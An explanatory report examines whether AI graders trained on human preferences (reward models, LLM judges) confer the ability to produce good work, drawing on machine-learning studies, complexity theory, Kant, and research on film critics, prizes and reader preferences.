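# Does predicting human judgments of quality give an AI the ability to produce quality?

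## The question and the terms it needs

Developers of AI systems that write or draw often train a second system to grade the output. The grader learns from records of what people liked, such as votes, ratings, sales or citations, and predicts what people will think of work it hasn't seen. This raises an old question about critics and artists: does the ability to tell good work from bad bring the ability to make good work?

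Short stories are a convenient case because users of r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum, write stories in answer to prompts and vote for the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) could pick the story with more votes in 2,480 pairs from the forum. Both stories in a pair answered the same prompt, and one had clearly more votes than the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, picked the winner 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Smaller models that the researchers trained on 43,827 other pairs from the forum reached 78%.

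So a program can rank two stories as readers do about three times in four. Can it therefore write a good one? For the best of the trained models the literal answer is no, because it takes in a story and puts out a single number. It has no means of putting out a sentence. Claude can write stories, but its 73% comes from a test in which it wrote no fiction at all. Fein and colleagues still suggest that a strong grader might help to improve the writing of other models. That is a reasonable suggestion, and it is a different claim from saying that the grader can write. People often run three claims together here:

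1. The direct claim: a model that predicts people's verdicts can itself produce work that people will think good.
2. The selection claim: a predictor joined to a supply of drafts yields better work, because it can pick out the better drafts.
3. The training claim: a system that makes things becomes a better maker if its developers train it on the predictor's scores.

Imagining the predictor removed helps tell the three claims apart. If only the selection claim is true, the improvement disappears, because the drafts themselves never got better. If the training claim is true, the developers can delete the predictor after training and the maker keeps what it gained. If the direct claim is true, no separate maker was needed. The claims are each tested in later sections.

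Fein and colleagues ran one small experiment on selection. They had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, ranked the stories with their best trained grader, and showed the top and bottom story for each prompt to 46 paid readers. The readers chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%, a real but modest preference given that these were the stories the grader ranked best and worst. The experiment didn't test whether the grader could have written either story.

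### Generators and judges

A generator is the model that produces the works. Machine learning papers call it the policy. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce a different story on each run. In effect, the generator gives every possible story a probability, so some come up often and most almost never.

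A judge is any person or model that scores or ranks works. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) prompted to do this, as Claude was above when asked to compare two stories. A learned judge is a model trained on human verdicts to score or rank works. It is usually called a reward model if developers use its score to select a generator's outputs or train the generator. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a technical monograph on systems that make images by gradually removing noise, describes the same procedure for those systems and also starts from "a learned judge".

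In this report, true quality means the value that a work has for the people it is for, which a judge's score is meant to track. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) represent it as a "ground truth reward", a function that they assume exists but that nobody can observe directly. In the Reddit case, votes stand in for true quality, though Fein and colleagues themselves point out that people also upvote for social reasons and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

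### How a judge learns from pairs

Most learned judges train on pairs, each consisting of two works and a record of which one people preferred. The standard method rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, derives it as follows. Suppose that each story has a hidden strength, a positive number, and that the chance of story A beating story B is A's share of their combined strength. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins three times in four. It is more convenient to work with scores that can also be negative, so write each strength as the exponential of a score r. A line of algebra then gives the Bradley-Terry formula:

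P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the judge scores story A at 2.0 and story B at 1.0, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. It would be 50% if the scores were equal and about 95% if A scored 3 points higher.

To build the judge, developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of a text into one number, the score. They feed it both stories of a pair, and the formula turns the two scores into a probability for the story that people chose. The penalty for that pair is the negative logarithm of this probability. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if people chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a confident mistake is penalized much more than a confident success. The training procedure then adjusts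 the model's internal numbers to lower the penalty and repeats this over all the pairs, without any information about why people chose one story over the other.

Lambert notes that the formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no zero, and two dreadful stories one point apart produce the same prediction as two excellent stories one point apart. The judge learns from its data only how stories compare with each other. A story can win most of its comparisons because the competition is weak, so a high score doesn't establish that it is good.

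The formula also puts all works on a single line from weak to strong and treats disagreement between people as noise around it. If half the readers love story A and hate story B while the other half feel the reverse, the best available prediction is a 50% chance that a reader prefers A. The prediction would also be 50% if every reader found both stories equally dull, though the two situations are very different for a publisher.

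### Accuracy, and two uses for a judge

The usual measure of a judge is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the same work as people did. The 73% and 78% above are pairwise accuracies. In Razin and colleagues' notation, the judge is right about a pair when its score difference has the same sign as the difference in true quality, regardless of size.

A judge's accuracy depends on the pairs it is tested on. Fein and colleagues reasonably dropped pairs of stories with nearly equal votes, since a gap of one or two votes could be chance, but this also removed many of the hard cases. A judge that scores 78% on stories that differ clearly in popularity may do worse in use, where it will have to compare twenty drafts by the same generator, which tend to resemble one another.

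Lambert describes two such uses. In the first, which practitioners call best-of-N, the generator writes N drafts and the one with the highest score is kept. This doesn't change the generator. The second, reinforcement learning, changes the generator through training. The generator writes some stories, the judge scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the generator to make stories like the high scorers more likely and stories like the low scorers less likely. The cycle then repeats with the changed generator. The full recipe, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps: train a language model to follow requests, train a judge on human preferences, and use the judge's scores to train the language model further.

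Without a limit, this last step can move the generator far from where it started, to kinds of text on which nobody checked the judge. Developers therefore track the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far the new generator's probabilities have moved from those of the original. It is the average, over all possible outputs, of log(new probability / old probability), with each output weighted by its new probability.

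Suppose a generator can write only two openings for a story and at first uses each half the time. The KL divergence from that starting point is zero if training changes nothing, about 0.37 if training shifts the split to 90% and 10%, and about 0.64 if it shifts the split to 99% and 1%. Razin and colleagues describe the standard training goal as maximizing the average score minus the KL divergence multiplied by a constant that the developers choose. A large constant keeps the generator close to its original behavior, while a small one lets it change more to raise the score.

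Razin and colleagues prove that the most accurate judge is not necessarily the best trainer, for reasons discussed under the training claim. Their result is a reason not to infer any of the three claims from an accuracy figure.

### Taste and genius

In section 48 of the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant says that judging beautiful objects takes taste, while producing them takes genius, by which he means an inborn talent for making things that no rule could have specified in advance. Taste, he writes, is "merely a judging and not a productive faculty". A few sections earlier, he gives the example of the anatomist Petrus Camper, who wrote a precise account of what makes a good shoe but who, Kant is sure, could never have made one. Kant also thinks that a finished work can show genius without taste, or taste without genius. A poem that shows only taste may be neat and elegant but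 lack spirit.

Of the three claims, Kant rejects only the direct one here. In the same section he describes an artist who has trained his taste on many examples, checks his work by it, and after many laborious attempts arrives at a form that satisfies him. This artist is both drafting and selecting. Kant says that genius on its own can produce "original nonsense", and when genius and taste conflict, he would rather give up some of the genius. He calls taste the discipline, or training, of genius, which clips its wings and gives it direction. But in his account, taste cannot supply the talent.

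It is unclear how much of this applies to machines. Kant makes the separation because he thinks beauty follows no rule that anyone could write down, so no artist can teach the skill as a set of rules. But language models learn to write from examples, and Kant held that artists pass on their art through examples too, though he said it is hard to explain how this is possible.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "taste" to cover both judging and producing. It defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact. It cites Kant's idea of taste as a sense shared by a community, but does not adopt his division between taste and genius. Its mathematical definitions nevertheless measure the two abilities separately. Judging ability is the share of paired papers in which a model picks the one with the higher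 expected citations. Proposing ability is the expected impact of the ideas a model comes up with when it starts from a given paper. A model could score well on one and badly on the other, and Tong and colleagues train two models, a Scientific Judge on citation data and a Scientific Thinker on the Judge's verdicts. Calling both abilities "taste" does not show that a model with one will have the other. If the Thinker's ideas are good, that would support the training claim, but it would not be evidence for or against the direct claim.

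### Do good judges tend to be good makers?

There is some evidence that the two abilities go together in language models. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 16 base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training in answering requests. Such models are poor at producing what a user asks for, so the researchers tested them as judges. They built 28,683 pairs of responses in medicine, law and finance, instruction-following, and creative writing. One response in each pair met every item on a list of written criteria, while the other was about as long but failed one to five of them. Each base model's accuracy on these pairs was closely correlated with the quality of what its fully trained version produced on standard tests. The correlation was above 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.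 Scores on ordinary multiple-choice knowledge tests predicted that quality only weakly.

Li and colleagues take this to mean that a model can have an internal understanding of quality before it can produce work of that quality. They may be right, and the finding is useful for choosing which base model to develop further, whatever the explanation. But it supports the direct claim less than it appears to. Within a family of models, the larger ones generally judged better, and larger models usually write better too, so both abilities may simply reflect more and better learning from text. Size doesn't explain every difference, since a model with 4 billion parameters judged better than an older one with 7 billion, and also ended up ahead of it after reinforcement learning on medical questions. But the newer model may have had better training data, which would help with both judging and producing.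 The correlation between the two abilities therefore doesn't show that training a model to judge would improve what it produces.

Comparing whole models is also a coarse method. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) compares results question by question. It records whether a model answers each question correctly and whether the same model correctly grades another model's answer. It then measures how strongly the two are correlated, holding fixed whether the graded answer is correct, because otherwise they could be correlated merely because some answers are easier to grade than others. This method works for questions that have a correct answer, but a short story has no correct answer. For stories, the cleanest test of the direct claim would be to take one model, improve only its judging, and see whether readers like its own stories better.

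## Why judging can be easier than making, and when it is not

The selection and training claims both depend on a judge that recognizes good work more reliably than the generator produces it. Researchers often assume such judges are available because judging seems easier than making. They support this with arguments about computation, statistics and human memory. Nobody developed these arguments for creative work such as stories or symphonies, and they only partly apply to it.

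### Checking and searching

Sudoku is a standard example of a task that is easier to check than to do. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a finished grid is trivial.

Computer scientists make the difference between solving a problem and checking a solution precise with two classes of problem. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Everything in P is also in NP. No one has proved whether everything in NP is also in P, but most computer scientists think it isn't. If they are right, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but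 slow to find.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *Reasons to believe* (2006), gave ten arguments that P and NP differ. One is that the world would be very different if they were equal: "Everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart". On this view, predicting judgments of quality would give an AI the ability to produce quality if P equalled NP, but it doesn't, because P probably does not equal NP.

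The remark applies only to a very unusual kind of appreciation. The mathematics assumes a checking procedure that is quick and correct on every possible input. A concertgoer has only judged pieces that somebody thought worth performing, which are a tiny and favorable sample of all possible sequences of notes. In the comments under the post, someone who appears to be Aaronson limits the point to creativity whose results a computer can rapidly check, and concedes that Mozart is "a tougher sell" than his other examples, the mathematician Gauss and the investor Warren Buffett.

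Suppose that P did equal NP, and that someone had a program that predicted quite well whether listeners would enjoy a piece of music. A fast search could then find a sequence of notes that the program accepts. But the program also accepts some bad pieces by mistake, and the search has no way to separate these from masterpieces. Searching for the highest possible score would be worse, because a piece that the program overrates by enough will outrank every masterpiece, and the search will return that piece instead. The search could reliably produce great symphonies if the program judged them perfectly.

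NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it isn't evidence that checking is easy in general. The dispute is over whether writing a good novel is one of those problems.

### The price of a search

An AI that can judge quality can also produce it by a crude method, which is to generate candidates and test each one until something passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and concludes that the difference between judging and making lies in how much work the search takes. Predicting human judgments therefore does give an AI the ability to produce quality, but this is of little practical use when the search takes too many attempts.

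If a generator writes a good draft once in a million attempts, finding one takes a million attempts on average, even with a judge that is never wrong. At one cent per draft, the average cost is $10,000. A million attempts still have a 37% chance of producing no good draft, and a 95% chance of success takes about three million. The judge is already perfect, so only a generator that writes good drafts more often can reduce the number of attempts needed.

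Even one good story in a million attempts is a high success rate compared with random typing. There are about 10^143 ways to fill a 100-character line using 26 letters and a space, and nearly all of them are gibberish. A generator that succeeds that often has already ruled out almost all such text before a judge picks from its attempts.

The rarer good work is, the more accurate a judge has to be. If only one draft in a million is good, and a judge accepts every good draft but also one bad draft in 10,000, it is right 99.99% of the time. Yet among a million drafts it will accept about 100 bad ones along with the good one, so a draft that passes has only about a 1% chance of being good.

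Motwani and colleagues add that creative work makes the search longer, because a story should be both good and new, and looking for something new means moving away from the familiar text a generator is most likely to write. Novelty can also make judging harder, because a reader who has never seen the original can't tell that a story is a copy.

### Boundaries and distributions

The statistical argument is that judging requires a system to learn less than making does. A judge has to learn a boundary between better and worse work, while a generator has to learn a distribution, meaning how probable every possible text should be. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) note in *The Future of Facts* that boundaries are generally easier to learn than distributions.

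A judge can do well using only the features that separate good stories from bad ones, while a generator must also get right everything they have in common, such as grammar and consistent character names. If most of the stories readers reject contain spelling mistakes and most of those they like don't, a judge could do well just by counting the mistakes, but a generator that had learned only to spell couldn't write a story worth reading. Errors also accumulate for the generator, because it makes a long series of choices where the judge makes one. If each word of a 1,000-word story independently had a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, and a single unacceptable word spoiled the story, only 37% of stories would be acceptable.

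So the argument applies to creative work, but the spelling example also shows its weakness. The judge learned quickly because it used spelling as a shortcut, which works only while good and bad stories differ in spelling. Once every draft comes from a generator that spells perfectly, the judge can't tell good drafts from bad ones.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, set out how judges and generators are related mathematically. Any judge's scores define a generator, which writes each story with probability

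P(story) = exp(r(story)) / (sum of exp(r) over all possible stories)

where r is the judge's score. If only two stories were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, this generator would write the first one 73% of the time. In this sense a judge already contains a generator. But with real texts the sum runs over every possible story, and nobody can compute it. Getting close takes reinforcement learning or some other expensive search. The opposite direction is easy, since a generator already gives every text a probability, and the logarithm of that probability can serve as a score. When Swamy and colleagues trained such scores on human preferences, though, they predicted new preferences less well than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data.

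This helps explain why training a generator with a judge, as RLHF does, usually works better than training it directly on records of people's preferences. The advantage is puzzling because the judge learns about preferences from those same records, so it can't add information and may lose some. Swamy and colleagues confirmed the advantage with models that summarized Reddit posts. Both approaches started from the same model and used the same preference data and training method. With the judge, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the judge rated highest and lowest became a new training pair. This approach's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, with OpenAI's GPT-4o doing the evaluation.

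Their explanation is that the rule behind people's preferences may be simpler than the behavior that satisfies it. In their maze example, a system can judge a route by knowing only that it should reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce a route it must know which way to turn at every junction. Training a judge first finds a simple rule, and the search for a generator can then be limited to generators that are the best response to some simple rule.

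If this is right, the detour should stop helping when judging is as complicated as making, and the researchers built two such cases. In one, the summaries were only two words long, so there was hardly anything to plan. In the other, the score was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a reference summary written by a person. An accurate judge would need to have memorized the reference summaries, and a system that had memorized them could write them out. The advantage almost disappeared in the first case and disappeared completely in the second.

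These are good tests, but the theory behind them has a gap, which Swamy and colleagues acknowledge. The textbook argument says that judges need fewer examples because there are fewer possible judges to choose among. In these experiments, the judge and the generator had nearly the same architecture, so there were about as many possible judges as possible generators. The explanation therefore also assumes that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, which researchers have often observed but explain in several different ways. Swamy and colleagues present their account only as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The account supports the training claim for summaries, but it extends to fiction only if readers' preferences follow a simple rule, which nobody has shown.

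### Recognition and recall

People find it easier to pick a name from a list than to remember it unaided. Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models. They invented 150 facts, such as "Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease", and trained eight models on sentences that stated them in various ways. All the models learned to confirm the facts before they could supply them. At some points in training, a model could confirm facts well above chance but almost never supply them. With more training, the gap usually closed. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to supply the invented ones much faster than the ability to confirm them.

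Large commercial models show the same stages. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor confirm the most obscure facts. They could confirm but not state facts that were somewhat better covered, and they could do both for the best-covered facts.

Of the three arguments, this one applies least to creative work. Recognition depends on matching something against what one has seen before, and a good new story has no earlier match. A judge that relied on recognition would favor stories that resemble admired ones. Davidson and colleagues put aesthetic judgment in a separate category, because people can recognize the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain it, and because nobody can measure the outcome objectively. Recognition can also lead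 a model to accept wrong answers. When the researchers changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one.

### Two measurements with one name

Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between judging and making, but they define it as two different quantities. Motwani and colleagues define it as the average quality of the draft that a model selects from its own, minus the average quality of a single draft. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as coverage, the chance that at least one draft is correct, minus the chance that the selected draft is correct.

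Suppose that a generator writes ten drafts for each of 100 prompts. Overall, 20% of the drafts are good, and 70 of the prompts have at least one good draft. The two definitions then give opposite impressions of the same judge:

| Judge | Selected draft is good | Gap as Motwani and colleagues define it | Gap as Saad-Falcon and colleagues define it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 20% | 0 points | 50 points |
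| Imperfect | 50% | 30 points | 20 points |
| Perfect | 70% | 50 points | 0 points |

A large gap is good under the first definition, which measures what selection gains, but bad under the second, which measures what selection misses. Neither definition accounts for the 30 prompts without a good draft, where no judge could help. From here on, this report uses the first definition.

Motwani and colleagues prove that when a judge chooses between two drafts, the gap is the product of two numbers: the average difference in quality between the drafts, and the judge's accuracy minus one half. Accuracy here gives more weight to pairs that differ more in quality. If two drafts typically differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With a perfect judge, it would be only 0.1. The gap is zero if the drafts are all equally good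 or the judge can't tell them apart. If the judge tends to prefer the worse draft, the gap is negative and selection lowers quality.

### How the gap varies

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between judging and making in several families of language models. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and scored them, and the researchers compared the accuracy of its high-scoring answers with that of all its answers. The smallest models solved some school mathematics problems, but with almost every scoring method, their high-scoring answers were no more accurate than their answers overall. With some methods, models that used more computation in their original training achieved a steadily larger share of the possible improvement.

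Models also scored one another's answers. A stronger judge increased the gap and a stronger generator reduced it, because a better generator's mistakes are harder to spot. The same judge may therefore become less useful for improving a generator as the generator gets better.

The gap also depended on the kind of task. On trivia questions it stayed below one percentage point, even for a model that answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues reason that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so asking it to check its answer adds little. But Davidson and colleagues later found a clear gap for facts that a model had encountered only a few times. They also used a different test, mostly asking models about answers supplied from outside, whereas Song and colleagues had each model check its own answers, and a model is likely to find its own mistakes plausible.

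The most surprising result was that most models gained nothing from checking their own Sudoku solutions, even though a grid is easy to check in theory and the puzzles were only four squares by four. Only the largest did. Qwen-2 72B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 9% of the puzzles, and 26% of the solutions it rated highly were correct. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data included examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking a Sudoku. How easy a task is to check in theory is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular model will check it.

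These tasks all have right answers, unlike writing fiction. Motwani and colleagues had two small Qwen models each compare their own stories in pairs and choose the best one. The chosen stories beat single drafts more than half the time, as judged by GPT-5.2, a large model from OpenAI. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was greater for the larger Qwen model. This shows that the small models' choices partly agree with GPT-5.2's, but not whether readers would agree with either.

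### The Generative AI Paradox

West, Lu and colleagues (2024) seemed to find the opposite pattern in an influential paper, *The Generative AI Paradox*. They argued that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to do so. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarizing an article. Each task had two versions, one that required writing an answer and one that required choosing the right answer from several. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model wrote better answers than people did but was worse than people at choosing the right one.

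This finding compares models with people, so it doesn't show that the models made things better than they judged them. A model could find judging easier than making and still fit the paradox, as long as people's advantage over it is larger in judging than in making. In the image tests, the program that drew pictures was less accurate than the programs that chose the picture matching a caption.

The study's more lasting finding is that GPT-4 was a poor judge of subtle errors. It always chose the right summary of a news article when the others were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people's accuracy stayed high. GPT-4 is long out of date, and later research, including the experiments on invented facts and the tests of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, has mostly found that models are better at judging than making. But subtle differences remain a problem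 for any judge that has to choose among similar drafts from one generator.

### A dispute about relying on judgment

The question matters in practice for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, including alignment research itself. If so, people could have AI systems do much of that research and focus on checking the results. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said more cautiously that evaluation is easier for "a lot of tasks that we care about".

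Leike accepts that there are exceptions. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he mentions that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing your name is easier than working out whether a scribble is your signature. He says it matters whether the exceptions include the things we are interested in, and he thinks academic research is not an exception.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputes the view that checking is generally easy, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. If it were, Wentworth argues, delegation would generally work, because a customer could leave the making to others and reject whatever was bad. But he expects that close study of almost any product in his house would reveal flaws that he missed when he bought it and would gladly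 have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

This is a good argument against the view that checking is easy, but it doesn't show that checking is harder than making. Wentworth could probably find the faults in his refrigerator sooner than he could build a better one. Both men may be right, because judging can be easier than making and still not be reliable enough. For selection and training, the judge's reliability is what matters. In the formula for two drafts, the gain depends on how often the judge picks the better draft, not on how hard the drafts were to write.

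Reliability also varies within a single field. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* observes that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. The same is true of written work. A short story is easier to judge because all of it is on the page. The author of a research paper knows whether the data are invented, but a reviewer who sees only the paper may be unable to tell.

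## Ticket sales, critics, audiences and experts as measures of quality

A reviewer who knew every fact about a work would still need a standard to judge it by. An AI trained to predict human verdicts gets its standard from the verdicts in its training data, so its developers must decide whose verdicts to collect. For a film, they could use ticket sales, audience ratings, critics' reviews, prizes, or the film's reputation decades later. These measures only partly agree, so an AI that predicts one well may predict another badly.

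### Critics, audiences and takings

Holbrook and Addis (2007), in *Taste versus the Market*, compared several of these measures for 219 films from 2000 and 192 from 2003. They measured critics' judgments by each film's average score on Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects reviews, and audiences' judgments by its average user rating on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). They measured popular appeal by the number of people who rated the film on IMDb in a later period, assuming that people recommend films they like. Their measure of market success combined the number of screens on which a film opened, its domestic ticket sales and its video rentals. In the table below, a negative correlation means that films that scored higher on one measure tended to score lower on the other.

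| Measures compared | Films of 2000 | Films of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' scores and audience ratings | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Critics' scores and popular appeal | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Critics' scores and market success | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| Audience ratings and market success | −0.28 | −0.19 |
| Popular appeal and market success | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Critics and audiences largely agreed about which films were good, but the films that sold best tended to have slightly lower scores from both. A judge trained on market success would therefore have learned a mild preference for films that critics and audiences rated lower. This result is plausible because people pay for a ticket before they know whether they will enjoy the film, and studios decide on the number of screens and much of the advertising before the public has seen it.

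The correlation of about 0.9 probably overstates how far the general public shares critics' taste. IMDb users mostly rate films they chose to watch, so people who hate horror films seldom lower a horror film's average. Some users will also have read the reviews first. Holbrook's earlier *Popular Appeal versus Expert Judgments* (1999) found that critics and ordinary filmgoers emphasize different criteria, though it questioned the common assumption that each group dislikes what the other likes.

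When Holbrook and Addis statistically removed the influence of market success from every measure, the correlation between critics' scores and popular appeal rose from about 0.25 to about 0.55. They conclude that ordinary consumers have better taste than earlier research suggested. That conclusion is fair for films with similar releases and sales, but a judge trained on raw sales figures learns from data without this correction.

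Ratings also depend on the wording of the question. Holbrook and Addis describe an earlier study of 200 recordings of the song "My Funny Valentine". Trained musicians and one group of students rated how excellent each recording was, while another group of students rated how much they enjoyed it. The musicians' ratings correlated at 0.55 with the students' ratings of excellence but only 0.37 with their ratings of enjoyment. Developers may therefore get different judgments if they ask raters "which is better?" rather than "which did you enjoy more?"

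The measures can also affect one another. Reinstein and Snyder (2005) distinguish two reasons why well-reviewed films might sell more tickets. In the influence effect, good reviews persuade people to see the film. In the prediction effect, critics and the public respond to the same quality, and the reviews don't affect sales. If influence is strong, a judge trained on ticket sales partly learns to predict critics' opinions.

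In 1997, Jehoshua Eliashberg and Steven Shugan tried to use timing to separate critics' influence on ticket sales from their ability to predict them. Critics' influence should be greatest in the first week or two, before filmgoers hear from their friends. They found that reviews were correlated with a film's later and total takings but not with its early takings, and concluded that critics predict success without causing it. Basuroy, Chatterjee and Ravid followed the same procedure in *How Critical Are Critical Reviews* (2003), with more mixed results. Reviews were correlated with takings throughout the first eight weeks, but the effect of bad reviews faded over time, which suggests influence. They admit that timing can't fully settle the matter, because critics who were good at predicting opening weeks would produce much the same pattern as critics who had influenced them.

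These positive correlations with box-office revenue conflict with the negative ones in the table, most likely because the studies sampled different films and treated the size of a release differently. Holbrook and Addis count the number of opening screens as part of success. Critics also vary. UC Davis' *Can Movie Reviews Predict Box Office Success* reports that praise from some critics doesn't signal a hit and that not every bad review signals a flop.

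Individual films show how much takings depend on distribution. *Almost Famous* had 35 positive reviews and 2 negative ones out of 47 counted by the trade paper *Variety*. It opened on 131 screens, took $2.4 million in its first week and finished with $32 million. *Blown Away* had bad reviews and opened with $10.3 million, though it ultimately did poorly. Per screen, *Almost Famous* took $18,320, close to the just over $19,000 taken by the first *Lord of the Rings* film, which opened on 3,359 screens and grossed $313 million. A film that opens on few screens concentrates its keenest fans there, so the per-screen figure for *Almost Famous* overstates its wider appeal. Still, the totals alone don't show that the two films drew similar crowds per screen. Basuroy and colleagues also found that stars and big budgets went with higher takings for films with mostly bad reviews, but made little difference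 to films with mostly good ones.

### Prizes and the test of time

Prize juries are meant to ignore ticket sales and recognize excellence. Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, checked how well their choices last. For films from 1950 to 1980, he used three lists of the best films of all time, compiled in the late 1990s. One came from a poll of more than 1,500 people in the American film world, one from a poll of critics, and one from the critic Leonard Maltin.

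In 18 of the 31 years, the Oscar for best picture didn't go to the film that later opinion ranked highest. *The Greatest Show on Earth* won for 1952 and is on none of the three lists, while *Singin' in the Rain*, which is on all three, wasn't nominated for the award. *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the only film of 1968 on all three lists, didn't win either. Some misses were unavoidable, because two great films can come out in the same year and only one can win, but Ginsburgh finds that this doesn't explain most of them. The Oscars still did better than other awards, such as the Golden Globes, where 45 of 65 winners are on none of the lists.

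He found a similar pattern with the Booker Prize, a British award for fiction. As a rough measure of lasting quality, he counted the editions of each winning or shortlisted novel published 11 to 20 years after the prize. Of 14 winners, three had more editions than any shortlisted rival, nine had fewer than at least one rival, and two tied for the most.

Simonton (2004), in *Film awards as indicators of cinematic creativity and achievement*, gives a more favorable picture of experts. He studied 1,132 films from 1975 to 2002 that had received at least one award or nomination, and found strong agreement among seven award-giving bodies. This is compatible with Ginsburgh's results, because experts who share the fashions of their time can agree with one another and still disagree with later experts. Choosing the best of five strong nominees is also much harder than telling strong films from weak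 ones. Ginsburgh's results suggest that juries often fail to pick the best nominee, but don't show that they nominate bad work.

Prizes may affect an artist's later reputation, which Ginsburgh treats as the closest thing to true quality. He sees no particular reason why prizes given decades earlier should do so, but his third case, the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium, suggests that they can. The competition draws lots for the order in which its twelve finalists play, and those who play on the first evening, or first on any evening, tend to rank lower. Ginsburgh used this random order, along with the pianists' sex, to isolate the part of the ranking that was unrelated to how well they played, and found that a better rank led to more recordings and higher ratings from critics later on. Sex is a doubtful choice because it could affect a musician's career directly. But if the result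 holds, some pianists have lasting reputations partly because they drew a good slot.

Winning an Oscar may likewise have helped some winners onto the later lists, which would make the Academy's record look better than it is. Lasting reputation also takes decades to form, so developers would have to wait for the verdicts, and a judge trained on them would have learned only from old work.

### Expert and general readers

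The clearest evidence of divided opinion about AI writing comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). In this study, 28 writers hired from leading American master's programs in creative writing imitated 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, which contained 20 sample passages by the author, a description of their style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the new passage.

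Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they chose the one closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants.

The results come as odds ratios, meaning the odds that readers chose the AI passage divided by the odds that they chose the human one. A value above 1 favors the AI. These ratios make preferences look more lopsided than they are, because every vote for one passage is a vote against the other. If readers choose the AI passage 58% of the time, its odds are 58 to 42, or about 1.38. The human passage's odds are 42 to 58, or about 0.72, and dividing the first number by the second gives 1.9. Reversing this arithmetic turns each ratio back into a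 percentage:

| Readers | AI passages | Better written: odds ratio | AI chosen | Closer in style: odds ratio | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| General readers | Prompted | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Writers | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

The first two rows matter most for anyone building a judge, because the general readers and the writers read the same passages and came to opposite conclusions about which were better written. A judge trained on the general readers' choices would tend to score the AI passages higher than one trained on the writers' choices, though each could accurately predict the preferences of its own group.

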